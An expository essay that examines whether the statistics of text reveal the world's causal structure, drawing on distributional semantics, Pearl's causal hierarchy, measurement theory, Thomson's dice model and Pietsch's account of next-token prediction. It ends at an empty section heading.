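# The distributional hypothesis and the causal structure of the world: what text statistics reveal

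## What the distributional hypothesis says and what is disputed

The distributional hypothesis is the idea from linguistics that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, illustrates it with "cat" and "dog", which both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Linguists in the 1950s applied the idea by hand. Large collections of digital text (corpora) and cheap computing later made it possible for programs to compare the contexts of many thousands of words at a time. Boleda describes the large language models behind today's chatbots as a generalization of this line of work.

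The distributional hypothesis is often linked to a more ambitious claim, that a system learns what causes what if it learns the statistics of text well enough. The argument is that people write about the world, so the statistics of their writing reflect how the world works. The claim may be wholly or partly true, but it does not follow from the distributional hypothesis, and it is easy to mistake evidence for the hypothesis for evidence of the causal claim.

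### Harris and Firth

Zellig Harris, an American linguist, wanted to describe a language using only a record of its utterances, not its history or meaning. In *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951), quoted in Lenci and Sahlgren's textbook *Distributional Semantics*, he defined the environment of an element, such as a sound or a word, as its neighborhood within an utterance. He defined the element's distribution as the total of all the environments in which it occurs.

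Three years later, in "Distributional Structure", Harris tied distribution to meaning. He found that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost identical environments, except in sentences that contain both words, and he called such pairs synonyms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments. One can consult either, but only an oculist tests eyesight. Harris treated the amount of difference between two words' environments as a rough measure of their difference in meaning. He summarized this as "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

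Harris never stated the distributional hypothesis under that name. Later writers did, and their wordings differ in important ways. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) separates two claims that Harris conflated: words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Computational work depends on the second claim, inferring meanings from contexts, because programs can count contexts. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) also states the claim in this direction but sensibly qualifies it with "tend to", since Harris himself had a counterexample. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) recounts his observation that a speaker can report having bumped into a pole after a small accident, or into a Pole after meeting someone from Warsaw.

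The slogan of the distributional hypothesis comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette show that Firth was describing what he called meaning by collocation, which concerns the other words a word habitually appears with. He counted this as one of several modes of meaning, though textbooks quote the line as if it summed up a theory of meaning. For Firth, a full account also needed the "context of situation": who is speaking, what they are doing, which objects are around them and what effect the words have. His student T. F. Mitchell applied this approach at markets in what is now Libya, relating the language of buying and selling to the traders' occupations, origins and activities.

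Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", thought that text on its own captured only a small part of meaning. Harris was more willing to study language by itself, but he denied that it matches, piece by piece, a structure of meaning that could be discovered independently. Neither view gives much support to the claim that word statistics mirror the world.

### How researchers tested it

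Rubenstein and Goodenough published an early test of the hypothesis in 1965. They needed a measure of similarity in meaning that did not come from contexts, so they paid 51 college students to judge 65 pairs of nouns. Each student ranked the pairs by similarity, then scored each one from 0 to 4. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) lists some of the averages: 0.02 for cord and smile, 2.69 for food and fruit, and 3.65 for forest and woodland. The judgments were consistent. When fifteen students scored 36 of the pairs again two weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average scores of two separate groups correlated at 0.99, according to *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013).

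Rubenstein and Goodenough compared these ratings with the proportion of words that the two nouns' contexts had in common, using several definitions of context. Overlap tended to be greater for nouns with more similar meanings. But the shape of the relation led them to conclude that shared context was a reliable sign of similarity only for pairs very close in meaning, such as forest and woodland.

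Miller and Charles (1991), in *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity*, got a cleaner result with a different measure. They had people sort sentence contexts by the noun that belonged in them, and the closer two nouns were in meaning, the harder their contexts were to tell apart. The relation was linear in two separate corpora.

Both of these studies are correlational. McDonald and Ramscar (2001), in *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*, experimentally varied the contexts in which people read a word. They chose 20 words that their 48 participants would half know, such as "samovar", and wrote two short paragraphs for each, using the word exactly four times in each paragraph. One paragraph surrounded "samovar" with words typical of urns, and the other with words typical of kettles, like "boiled" and "electric". Participants then rated how similar a samovar is to an urn, or to a kettle,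 and the ratings moved toward whichever word the paragraph favored. To rule out the possibility that the paragraphs had only reminded people of real samovars, McDonald and Ramscar repeated the study with 20 new people and invented words ("balak" for "samovar"), and the effect remained.

Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the distributional hypothesis. The weak version claims only a correlation. Meaning, whatever it is, influences which words occur together, so an analyst can infer something about meaning from those patterns. Lenci compares meaning here to a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences what people observe. The strong version claims that repeatedly encountering a word in context helps to form a person's mental representation of its meaning. McDonald and Ramscar's samovar experiment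 supports the strong version, at least for unfamiliar words and for ratings that people give right after reading.

Lenci's strong version of the hypothesis concerns how people acquire word meanings from the contexts in which words appear. It is easily confused with the broader idea that text statistics reveal how the world works, but the two have little to do with each other. Someone could accept all of Lenci's version and still doubt that those contexts accurately record how ice, fevers or economies behave.

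### Four claims

Four claims are often made together but are better considered separately. Here, "text distribution" means the probabilities of words and word sequences in a body of text.

1. **The weak distributional hypothesis:** words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.
2. **The information claim:** the text distribution carries some information about the world.
3. **The world-structure claim:** the text distribution carries the world's causal structure (which things bring about which others) in a form that a learner can recover.
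4. **The recovery claim:** a model that learns to predict text does in fact recover that structure.

The weak hypothesis has decades of support. The information claim is hard to deny, since "penguin" turns up near "Antarctica" because penguins live there. The other two claims are disputed, and they can fail separately. Text might contain the causal structure even if a given training method fails to capture it.

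Antonyms show how far the weak hypothesis is from the world-structure claim. Programs in the tradition of Harris usually compare words by their shared neighbors. McDonald and Ramscar describe the simplest method: fix a list of context words, count how often each one appears within a few words of the target, and treat the row of counts as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per context word. The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which for counts runs from 0 (no shared neighbors) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). Suppose a small corpus gives these counts, which are invented for the purpose:

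| | water | weather | tap | melts | freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| cold | 42 | 33 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The cosine between "hot" and "cold" is 0.99, which makes them near neighbors. In one sense that is right, since both words describe temperature and either fits in "the water is too __". But the last two columns, the only ones that bear on what heat and cold do, hardly affect the result. If we swap those two columns, so that "hot" occurs with "freezes" and "cold" with "melts", the cosine stays exactly the same, even though such a corpus would have the physics backward.

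Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, responds to the complaint that simple distributional models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms. He argues that this distinction comes from outside the distributional method. People judge similarity quickly and consistently without being given a definition, and the method is meant to capture only this broad notion of similarity. This seems a fair defense of the weak hypothesis, but it also implies that the method is not meant to capture causal structure, which comes from outside it too.

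The antonym example cannot refute the world-structure claim, because the table still distinguishes "hot" from "cold" and the difference is lost only when the table is summarized as a cosine. A learner that used the whole text distribution would have much more information than cosines provide.

Suppose a learner has only medical books from before the germ theory of disease. "Ague" and "intermittent fever" appear in the same sorts of sentences and mean much the same, so the weak hypothesis holds. The books mention fevers together with marshes, and people near marshes really did fall ill more often, so the information claim holds too. But their writers blamed bad air, which is where malaria got its name. A learner that absorbed every regularity in the books would recover the writers' theory, so it would expect clean air to protect a sleeper and would see no point in keeping out mosquitoes.

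Modern text contains the right account of malaria because people ran the experiments and wrote down what they found. Defenders of the world-structure claim can reasonably count this in their favor. But the malaria example does not settle how much causal structure reaches text when nobody has stated it, through patterns in what people happen to mention. In work by Onnis and colleagues that Lenci reports, for example, the English verb "cause" tends to occur with bad events such as damage or trouble, and seldom with delight. A learner ought to pick up this regularity, but it is a fact about English rather than about causation. Critics of the world-structure claim generalize from such cases by comparing text to a measuring instrument, whose readings need not be distributed like the things that produce them.

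A separate, older objection is that these models lack grounding, a connection between their words and the things those words refer to. Boleda notes that newer models that also take in images partly address this objection. Images do not settle the causal question, however, because a photograph of a wet street does not show whether rain or a burst pipe made it wet.

### What causal structure is

A structural causal model gives "causal structure" an exact meaning. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that determines its value from the values of its direct causes plus a background term for everything the model leaves out. In symbols, X = f(parents of X, U), where the parents are the direct causes and U is the background term. The rule runs only from causes to effect, so hosing down the street does not make it rain, even though rain makes the street wet.

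The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this mathematics, distinguishes three kinds of question about such a model: which things occur together, what happens if somebody acts, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Suppose that 20 of 100 people wake up with a headache. Sixteen of the 20 happen to have pills in the house and take one, and nobody else takes any. A quarter of the headaches last past noon whatever the person does, half last past noon unless the person takes a pill, and the remaining quarter clear up by noon anyway.

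**Seeing.** At noon, 4 of the 16 people who took a pill (25%) still have a headache, compared with 3 of the other 84 (about 4%). Someone who learns only that a neighbor took a pill this morning should therefore think a headache at noon more likely. This prediction is sound, but it would be a terrible basis for advice about pills.

**Acting.** If somebody gives a pill to all 100 people, only the 5 stubborn headaches remain. If somebody hides all the pills, 15 headaches remain. Pearl calls this an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of letting the usual rule decide who takes a pill. He writes the resulting probability as P(headache | do(pill)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(headache | pill). In this example, headaches are more common among people who take pills, even though the pills cure headaches.

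**Imagining.** Anna woke with a headache, took a pill and felt fine by noon. Would she have been fine without it? Her recovery rules out a stubborn headache, the type that persists even with a pill. Two thirds of the remaining possible headaches need a pill, so the chance that she would still have been in pain is two thirds. The calculation infers Anna's background term from what happened, then removes the pill and applies the rules again. It requires an assumption about how many headaches are of each type, because group averages alone don't determine the answer.

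Someone who saw only the pills and the noon headaches, but knew nothing about the mornings, could fit the data equally well with a model in which the pills cause the headaches. More generally, it has been proved that observations cannot determine causes without further assumptions.

### Predicting the next token, and looking inside

The recovery claim concerns models that learn by predicting the next token. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She left the ice in the sun and it", a good model puts most of the probability on "melted". In training, the program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A p of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a p of 0.1 gives a penalty of about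 2.3. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text.

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the text distribution. Nothing in the procedure refers to ice or the sun, so if the model learns causal structure, it does so because that helps with prediction. There is a decent argument that it would help. Text describes more situations than any model could store, and a compact set of rules about melting covers cases that no list of remembered sentences does. The counterargument is that simpler regularities may predict nearly as well, and training rewards a correct guess equally however the model reached it. Which of these a model learns is an empirical question. Chatbots complicate the evidence because developers train them further, on human feedback and on tasks with checkable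 answers, so a chatbot's abilities may not come from text prediction.

Good answers alone don't settle the matter either, because text is full of statements about what pills do, including the results of trials, and a model can repeat them without working anything out. Researchers therefore also examine a network's internal activity with a probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from that activity. To test whether a network tracks if a door in a story is open, they would run it on many short stories, record the activity at the last token of each, and fit a linear formula that predicts from those numbers whether the door is open. They would then test the formula on stories that weren't used to fit it. If it predicts well, the state of the door is present in the activity in an accessible form. A network that tracks the states and rules of what a text is about in this way has what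 researchers call a world model.

A successful probe shows only that certain activity in the network correlates with open doors, and the network may not use that activity. To find out, researchers can change the activity so that the probe reads "closed" and check whether the network continues the story as if the door were shut. If it does, this intervention shows that the encoded state of the door affects what the model writes, but not that the model has the rule that a push opens the door and a lock prevents it. To test for that rule, researchers have to change the story itself in ways the model could not have copied from its training text.

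## The argument from measurement

Critics of the world-structure claim compare text to the readings of an instrument. The instrument is a person, who notices some things and misses others, wants something from the reader and has habits of speech. The argument has three steps:

1. Text is an effect of speakers' perceptions, aims and habits, as well as of the things they speak about.
2. Effects need not be distributed like their causes.
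3. So the text distribution need not have the form of the world's causal structure.

Hardly anyone disputes that text leaves out some of what produced it. *Text analysis and deep learning* (2021) notes that knowledge and intent help generate language but are not visible in the text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat an utterance as a joint effect of the speaker's meaning and the context, some of which no analysis of the words alone can recover.

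Mark Lauer's thesis *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, from the 1990s, contains an early and clear statement of the step from causes to effects. Lauer wanted programs to interpret phrases by starting from what a speaker was likely to mean, which required distinguishing counts of wordings, of intended meanings, and of things in the world. "I'm fine", "not bad" and "pretty good" are different answers to "How are you?" with essentially one meaning, so a count of sentences is not a count of meanings. A count of meanings is not a count of things either, because how often a thing occurs is only one of the factors that affect how often people refer to it. Department store catalogs often mention unique gifts, though such gifts are extremely rare, and a newspaper report of a death most likely concerns a murder, though illness kills far more people.

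Lauer also describes a habit of speakers that would produce such gaps. They try to be concise, so they use words only to choose among the possibilities that the situation leaves open, and whatever both sides take for granted goes unsaid. This is an awkward property in an instrument, because the most dependable facts about the world are often the ones that everybody takes for granted. (Researchers call the resulting gap reporting bias.)

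All of this concerns how often things are mentioned, not what causes what. People who read a newspaper full of murders get a wrong idea of how people usually die, but they still get a fairly good idea of how knives injure people. It takes more argument to show that text lacks causal structure than to show that its frequencies are distorted.

A popular version of that further argument uses photographs. Suppose someone trains a program on a vast number of pictures of coffee cups, all taken with the same lens, at the same distance and from the same few angles. The program learns which pixels tend to go together and generates new pictures of cups that look fine. But it cannot determine what the underside looks like, because the visible pixels are equally compatible with a plain base, a chipped one or none at all. On this view, viewers credit the program with knowledge of three-dimensional objects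 only because such objects caused the photographs it copies, and language models likewise seem to know the world because people who do know it wrote the sentences.

The coffee-cup example treats two different limits as one. The first is a gap in the data. A person who had only those photographs couldn't draw the underside with any confidence either, just as nobody knew what the far side of the moon looked like until a spacecraft photographed it in 1959. The second is that the learner may fail to use information the data contain. Pictures of an object from several angles constrain the shape of its visible surfaces, and surveyors routinely compute shapes from photographs, but a program that only matched pixels might miss this information. The measurement argument is about whether the data contain the information.

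### What makes a reading a measurement

Psychologists have argued for a century about what makes a test valid, since they cannot observe attributes like intelligence directly. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. They contrast this with approaches that focus on correlation. For example, a thermometer's readings correlate with ice cream sales, but it measures temperature rather than sales because heat makes its liquid expand.

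McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that a supposed measure can fall short in two ways. Researchers may be confident that a trait exists but unsure whether changes in it drive the readings, or it may be unclear whether the trait exists at all.

Text passes this causal test for a fact if people would have written differently had the fact been different. Many facts meet this condition. For example, people would write about ice differently if it did not melt in the sun. But medical books from before the germ theory fail the test on the cause of malaria, because their writers would have produced much the same books if bad air really had been the cause. This suggests that it is useful to apply the test to each fact separately.

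The answer also depends on what "measures" means. In *Validity and Truth* (2003), Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh examine three theories that could define it: fundamental measurement theory, classical test theory and latent variable theory. The contrast between the last two matters most for text. In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is their average score over endless repetitions of the same test, so the test itself defines what it measures. By that standard, a large enough corpus trivially measures its own text distribution. Latent variable theory instead posits a quantity that exists apart from the test and influences the answers. The world-structure claim needs something like latent variable theory, because the world existed before anyone wrote about it.

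*Statistics is not measurement* (Uher, 2025) sets a stricter standard. Statistical methods analyze patterns in data regardless of what the data represent, whereas measurement requires a documented chain that connects each result to the quantity in question and to a known reference, such as the kilogram. When a shopkeeper weighs apples, the scale interacts with the apples. People set the price, however, and it changes with supply, demand and tariffs while the apples stay the same. On this account, word frequencies look rather like prices, since they depend partly on the things and partly on what people want to say and hear about them. A price is still evidence, though, because someone who knew the market well could infer a bad harvest from a rise in the price of apples.

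Borsboom and colleagues' two conditions are fairly easy to meet, because they require only that changes in the attribute change the outcome, not that the outcomes have the same distribution as the attribute. Three simple cases show how much or how little the two distributions can differ.

### A gauge that sticks

Suppose temperatures in a workshop are spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees, and the gauge on the wall is accurate up to 30 but can't show anything higher. Every temperature from 30 to 40 then gives a reading of exactly 30, so a quarter of all readings are 30. The average reading is 18.75, though the average temperature is 20. Someone who took the readings at face value would wrongly conclude that the workshop is at exactly 30 degrees unusually often.

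Coarse measurement can also hide causes. Suppose a machine fails whenever the temperature passes 35 degrees, but the log shows that it never fails at readings below 30 and fails half the time at a reading of 30. A deterministic mechanism then looks random, and no analysis of the log can find the threshold, because 32 and 38 degrees were both recorded as 30.

An engineer who knows that the gauge sticks, and that temperatures are evenly spread, can read "30" as "somewhere from 30 to 40, so 35 on average", but can't recover the individual temperatures.

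### A logarithmic scale

Suppose a quantity is spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, and a device displays its base-10 logarithm, which runs from 0 to 3. About 90% of the values are above 100, so about 90% of the readings fall in the top third of the scale, between 2 and 3. The distribution is no longer even, but no information is lost, because the original value for any reading y is 10^y.

The readings preserve causal relations too. If one quantity always makes a second twice as large as itself, their readings differ by about 0.30, the base-10 logarithm of 2. The rule has a different form, but the cause and effect are the same, and anyone can work out from the readings what doubling the cause would do.

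This depends on knowing the scale. Without that knowledge, a learner may have no way to invert a mapping that is invertible in principle. Uher points out that people know from the units that 1 kilogram, 2.205 pounds and 35.274 ounces are the same weight. If the logarithmic display had no label, its readings could equally well come from a logarithmic scale and an evenly spread quantity, or from an ordinary scale and a quantity that bunches near the top.

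### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that when people take a battery of mental tests, the table of correlations between the tests tends to form a "hierarchy". With the tests in the right order, the correlations shrink steadily along the rows and down the columns, and the ratio between any two columns stays roughly constant. Spearman took this pattern as proof that one factor, general ability, contributes to performance on all the tests.

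Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, showed with dice that the proof does not work. If someone throws a number of dice, leaves half of them lying and rethrows the rest, the first and second totals correlate at one half, because they have half their dice in common. More generally, if two totals share l dice, and one has m further dice and the other k, the correlation is

r = l / √((l + m)(l + k)).

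Thomson then designed ten imaginary tests built from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted toward one test each. The other 36 counted toward several, but none toward more than five, so there was nothing close to a general factor. Test d had 20 dice and test e had 21, with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244. Thomson compared the table of correlations with one from ten tests that did share a general factor, 19 dice common to them all. The two tables differed by 0.016 on average. Thomson estimated that researchers would have to test more than a thousand people before they could begin to guess which table their results came from.

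Thomson and some students also threw the dice, 5,220 in all, to simulate a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion should be near 1 when a general factor is present. It was 1.04 for the simulated class, and a stricter version was 1.01.

Spearman objected that the overlaps were prearranged, and they were. Thomson replied that this did not matter, because this arrangement and many others would meet the criterion for a general factor. He did not conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the calculations were consistent with either possibility.

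Thomson later developed the idea into a theory of "sampled bonds", which *A gaggle of g's* traces back to the dice. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) returned to it decades afterward in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In the sampling version, the overlaps arise by chance. Suppose there are 100 independent causes of equal size and each test draws 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, and the formula gives 25/√(50 × 50), or 0.5. The overlap typically varies by two or three causes, so nearly all the correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A single common cause that accounted for half the variation in every test would also produce correlations of 0.5.

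If the causes follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and every pair of tests shares exactly 25 of them, the scores have exactly the same joint distribution as scores from one common cause plus separate noise in each test. The scores then can't distinguish the two explanations, however many people take the tests. The explanations differ only in what they predict about interventions. Changing one of the hundred small causes slightly changes the scores on about half the tests, while changing a single common cause changes the scores on all of them.

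With less convenient distributions, the scores may contain further evidence. In the notebook entry *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Cosma Shalizi agrees that correlations can't distinguish Thomson's model from a common-factor model, but tentatively suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. If there are fewer common factors than tests, the expected scores must lie on a flat surface with fewer dimensions than there are tests. Thomson's model has more causes than tests and seems to impose no such limit.

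Principal components analysis compresses many test scores into a few composite ones. Borsboom (2006) complains that personality researchers use it to find five components, then describe them as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. The technique constructs its components from the scores, so a causal reading needs other support. The same caution applies to a tidy dimension in a space of word vectors.

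### Whether the inference works

The measurement argument, as stated, is valid, but it shows only that the text distribution need not have the form of the world's causal structure. It does not follow that a learner of the text distribution cannot recover causal structure from it, though people often draw this much stronger conclusion. The logarithmic scale is a counterexample, since its readings look nothing like the quantity measured, yet anyone who knows the scale can recover that quantity from them.

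Resemblance isn't sufficient either. A diary could accurately record who in a town took a pill and who had a headache at noon. Its distribution would match the town's exactly, but the diary alone wouldn't show that the pills cure headaches. So the shape of the distribution isn't the real issue, although the argument's most vivid examples are all about shape.

Text statistics contain enough information to identify the causal structure of the world if the mapping from world to text can be inverted, meaning that worlds with different causal structures always lead people to produce different text distributions. If two such worlds would lead to the same distribution, no learner can tell from text which one it is in. Mathematicians call this property identifiability, and whether it holds depends on what the learner may assume about how speakers work.

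The training corpus is also distinct from the distribution behind it. The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)* separates two claims that are often made together, that the frequencies in a training corpus reflect meaning and that a language model infers a good approximation of the probabilities that generated those frequencies. The post is skeptical of the second claim because researchers usually check only a small part of what a model could be asked. That is a fair worry about what the model has inferred, but it doesn't concern what the text distribution contains.

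The analogy has a weakness because gauges do not make assertions. A reading of 30 is only an effect of the temperature, but people often write statements about the instrument itself, such as "the gauge sticks at 30." Medical researchers explain why pill takers have more headaches, and criminologists explain that newspapers exaggerate murder. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) emphasize that people have put an immense amount of knowledge into text through centuries of writing, experimenting and research. They also argue that knowledge about the world does not require direct contact with the things it concerns, since earlier knowledge can serve as evidence for more. If so, a corpus contains some of the information needed to correct for distortions in its own statistics.

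A learner still has to work out which notes to trust, and a corpus contains many confident false claims about vaccines. The measurement argument helps little with this problem because it treats words as symptoms of what caused them, not as testimony, and it applies best to facts that people leave unstated.

### What prediction demands

The best-known reply to the measurement argument is that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produces it. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) cites a version from Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, who describes next-word prediction as a form of data compression. On his account, a model has to find the hidden laws that generated the data to compress them well, and in doing so it builds a world model. For example, a system that can do physics can much more easily predict the last number in a physics problem that isn't in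 its training text.

This reply accounts well for the sticky gauge's odd distribution. The best forecaster of the readings would represent both the even spread of temperatures and the gauge's fault, and derive the pile-up at 30 from the two together, rather than assume that temperatures are distributed like the readings. Training on prediction can therefore reward a model for representing the instrument as well as what it measures.

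But the immediate cause of a text is its writer. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a corpus as the work of speakers with many different belief states, from a legendary Viking hero to a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. To predict medical books from before the germ theory perfectly, a model would have to represent the theory that bad air causes disease. It would have to represent the role of mosquitoes only where the books recorded something that bad air did not explain, such as who fell ill in houses with closed windows. How much of the world a model has to represent therefore depends on how much of it is reflected in what the writers believed and recorded.

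Thomson's dice raise a harder problem. When two causal structures produce the same distribution, they predict equally well, so pressure to predict cannot favor the true one. At best the model has some other bias, such as one toward simpler explanations, but in Thomson's case that bias would favor the single common cause, which is wrong.

The physicist William Bialek raised a related doubt in *Thinking about the brain*, well before modern language models. Someone who had the full probability distribution of texts could generate samples that no statistical test would distinguish from real ones, and so pass a sort of Turing test. Bialek thought it was harder to say whether such a description would contain any notion of syntax or meaning.

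### Many speakers as many instruments

A corpus comes from millions of people, who make different errors. *Validity and the Research Process*, a book on research methods, follows the psychologist Donald Campbell and colleagues in treating agreement among different procedures as the main reason to trust a finding.

Suppose we add a second gauge that works from 10 degrees upward but sticks at 10 when the workshop gets colder. The two gauges agree between 10 and 30 degrees. On hotter days the old gauge stays at 30 while the new one keeps moving, and on colder days the reverse happens, with the new gauge stuck at 10. Someone who had only the paired readings, and assumed that both gauges respond to the same thing, could discover both faults, recover every temperature and find that the machine fails at 35. Photographs of a cup from enough angles work in a similar way.

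Readings from each gauge would be far less useful without a record of which were taken together. Texts supply some of this pairing, because different people write about the same war, drug or recipe, and often refer to one another.

Adding more speakers does not correct errors they all share. Averaging n independent errors of the same size shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, so the average of ten thousand independent reports is a hundred times as accurate as one report. But if ten thousand gauges all stick at 30, averaging their readings is no better than reading one of them. People have similar senses, similar interests and a similar reluctance to state the obvious, so they share many errors. They also copy from each other, so a thousand articles may provide no more independent evidence than one. The reply is strongest for matters that people approach from different directions. A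 plumber, a tenant and an insurer all write about burst pipes, for example, and each has reason to notice what the others leave out.

### Pietsch on what makes a difference

Pietsch, a philosopher of science, offers the most detailed positive account of how causal structure might get from text into a model. He starts from the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous. To find out which switch controls a ceiling light in an unfamiliar room, people flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference. If it doesn't, the switch is irrelevant, under certain assumptions. Pietsch calls this reasoning variational induction, because it relies on the variety of cases more than their number.

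In a language model, the preceding tokens correspond to the switches and the next token corresponds to the light. Pietsch illustrates this with four sentences about translation, each with its last word hidden from the model. One gives "Hund" as the German for the English word "dog". Replacing "word" with "token" doesn't change the correct ending, but replacing "German" with "French" changes it to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze".

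A model will get at least one sentence wrong, and incur a larger penalty in training, if it ignores the change from "German" to "French" or from "dog" to "cat", or if it treats the change from "word" to "token" as important. In Pietsch's account, if the corpus varies enough, repeated small adjustments that lower the penalty gradually sort the tokens that make a difference from those that do not, without the training program deliberately comparing sentences in pairs.

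Pietsch finds support in how developers prepare their data. They look for text from as many domains as possible, shuffle it so that each batch is a mixture, and delete repeated sentences. Deleting them would make little sense if repetition alone taught the model. He also accepts that some questions stay open when the text doesn't vary enough. For example, if two tokens always occur together, nothing in the corpus shows which one matters.

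The account depends on what Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition, which requires the cases being compared to agree in everything that might matter except the circumstances under test. An experiment that flips two switches at once violates it. For language models, he takes the condition to mean that the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token, and that any outside circumstances are either irrelevant or already reflected in the text. He grants that the condition can fail but thinks the models' success justifies the assumption after the fact.

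Success at predicting text does justify predictions about text, but the measurement argument begins from circumstances that affect writing without appearing in it. Suppose the town diary never mentions how anyone felt on waking. Two entries may then differ only in whether someone took a pill, and entries with a pill are more often followed by a headache at noon. Because the diary omits that people also felt different on waking, the method of difference would lead us to conclude wrongly that the pills cause headaches.

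Pietsch uses raincoats as an example of a misleading clue. Rain makes the street wet, while raincoats only tend to accompany rain, say in 95% of cases. He argues that training should teach a model to ignore raincoats, because relying on them even slightly leads to errors that relying on rain does not. That is right if the text always specifies whether it rained.

Suppose instead that it rains on half of all days and that diarists mention the rain on only half of the rainy ones. People wear raincoats on 95% of rainy days, whether or not the diarist mentions the rain, and on 5% of dry days. The diarists always note the raincoats. When an entry doesn't mention rain, the chance that it rained is one third. If such an entry mentions raincoats, the chance rises to about 90%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls below 3%. A model that ignored raincoats would predict wet streets much worse than one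 that used them, so training would favor the second. The model could still learn that handing out raincoats does not wet the street, but only if other texts describe raincoats in dry weather, such as at a fitting or on a film set. Pietsch would presumably say that this is why varied contexts matter.

Accordingly, he writes that causal structure in the text represents relationships in the world "if the training corpora are adequately chosen". He thinks the training cases should cover most of the relevant combinations of circumstances and outcomes, and that developers can judge whether they had enough data only afterward, from the quality of the model's predictions. But a model can predict text well and still have learned the writers' mistakes. To support conclusions about the world, an adequate corpus also needs reports from people who changed one thing and wrote down what happened.

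Such reports are common in cooking, plumbing, software and medicine, where people constantly try things and describe the results. They are less common for national economies, where nobody can change one policy and hold the rest fixed. A library of books on marsh fevers would satisfy the condition only if some of them included comparisons between people who slept under mosquito nets and similar people who did not.

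## What can be proved about recovering causes from text

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the causal hierarchy theorem. Pearl ranks causal questions, from lowest to highest, as questions about seeing, acting and imagining, and the theorem shows that answers to the lower kinds almost never determine answers to the higher ones. This is a mathematical reason why a corpus needs reports of experiments as well as reports of what people happened to see.

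### Rain and wet ground

Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings. The ground is wet on 90% of the rainy mornings and on 10% of the others. Anyone who keeps records for long enough will get this table:

| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 27% | 3% |
| No rain | 7% | 63% |

The table fits a model in which wet ground causes rain just as well as it fits the obvious one, in which rain causes wet ground. In the reversed model, the ground gets wet on 34% of mornings, for reasons outside the model. It then rains with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, if the ground is wet, and with probability 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05, if it is dry. Multiplying these probabilities out gives exactly the four percentages in the table.

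The two models predict different results from hosing the ground. The probability of rain stays at 0.3 if rain causes wetness, but rises to about 0.79 if wetness causes rain. Collecting more records won't show which model is right, because both predict the same records.

Timestamps would help a little. If the rain always comes first, the wetness can't have caused it. But the data would still fit a third model, in which a hidden factor picks one of the four combinations each morning, with the probabilities in the table, and neither rain nor wetness affects the other. Under this model, if you made it rain, the ground would be wet only 34% of the time.

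Constructing a model like this third one is also a main step in the proof. Whenever one variable affects another, it is possible to build another model that produces the same observations but in which a single hidden cause sets all the variables at once. In that model, intervening on one variable does not change the others.

An effect can also exist without showing up in the records. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from Pearl, half of all patients would recover with or without a drug, a quarter would recover only with it, and a quarter would die either way. The people who take the drug are those who would die regardless, plus half of those who would recover regardless. Half of the patients in each group, takers and non-takers, recover, so the drug looks useless. But giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

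The "almost" in the theorem applies to the step from the effects of actions to counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened had things been different. Experiments determine the counterfactuals in a few special models, such as one where a variable is an exact copy of another, but a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them. Observation alone is never enough to determine the effects of all actions.

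Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading this as a general impossibility result, because modest assumptions can make it possible to infer causes from observations. Suppose a sprinkler runs on a timer that ignores the weather. In the records, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but both are related to wet ground. If wet ground caused the rain, the sprinkler would be related to rain too. So if we assume there are no coincidences or hidden causes, we can infer from observations alone that rain and the sprinkler each cause wet ground.

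### Why text is a different case

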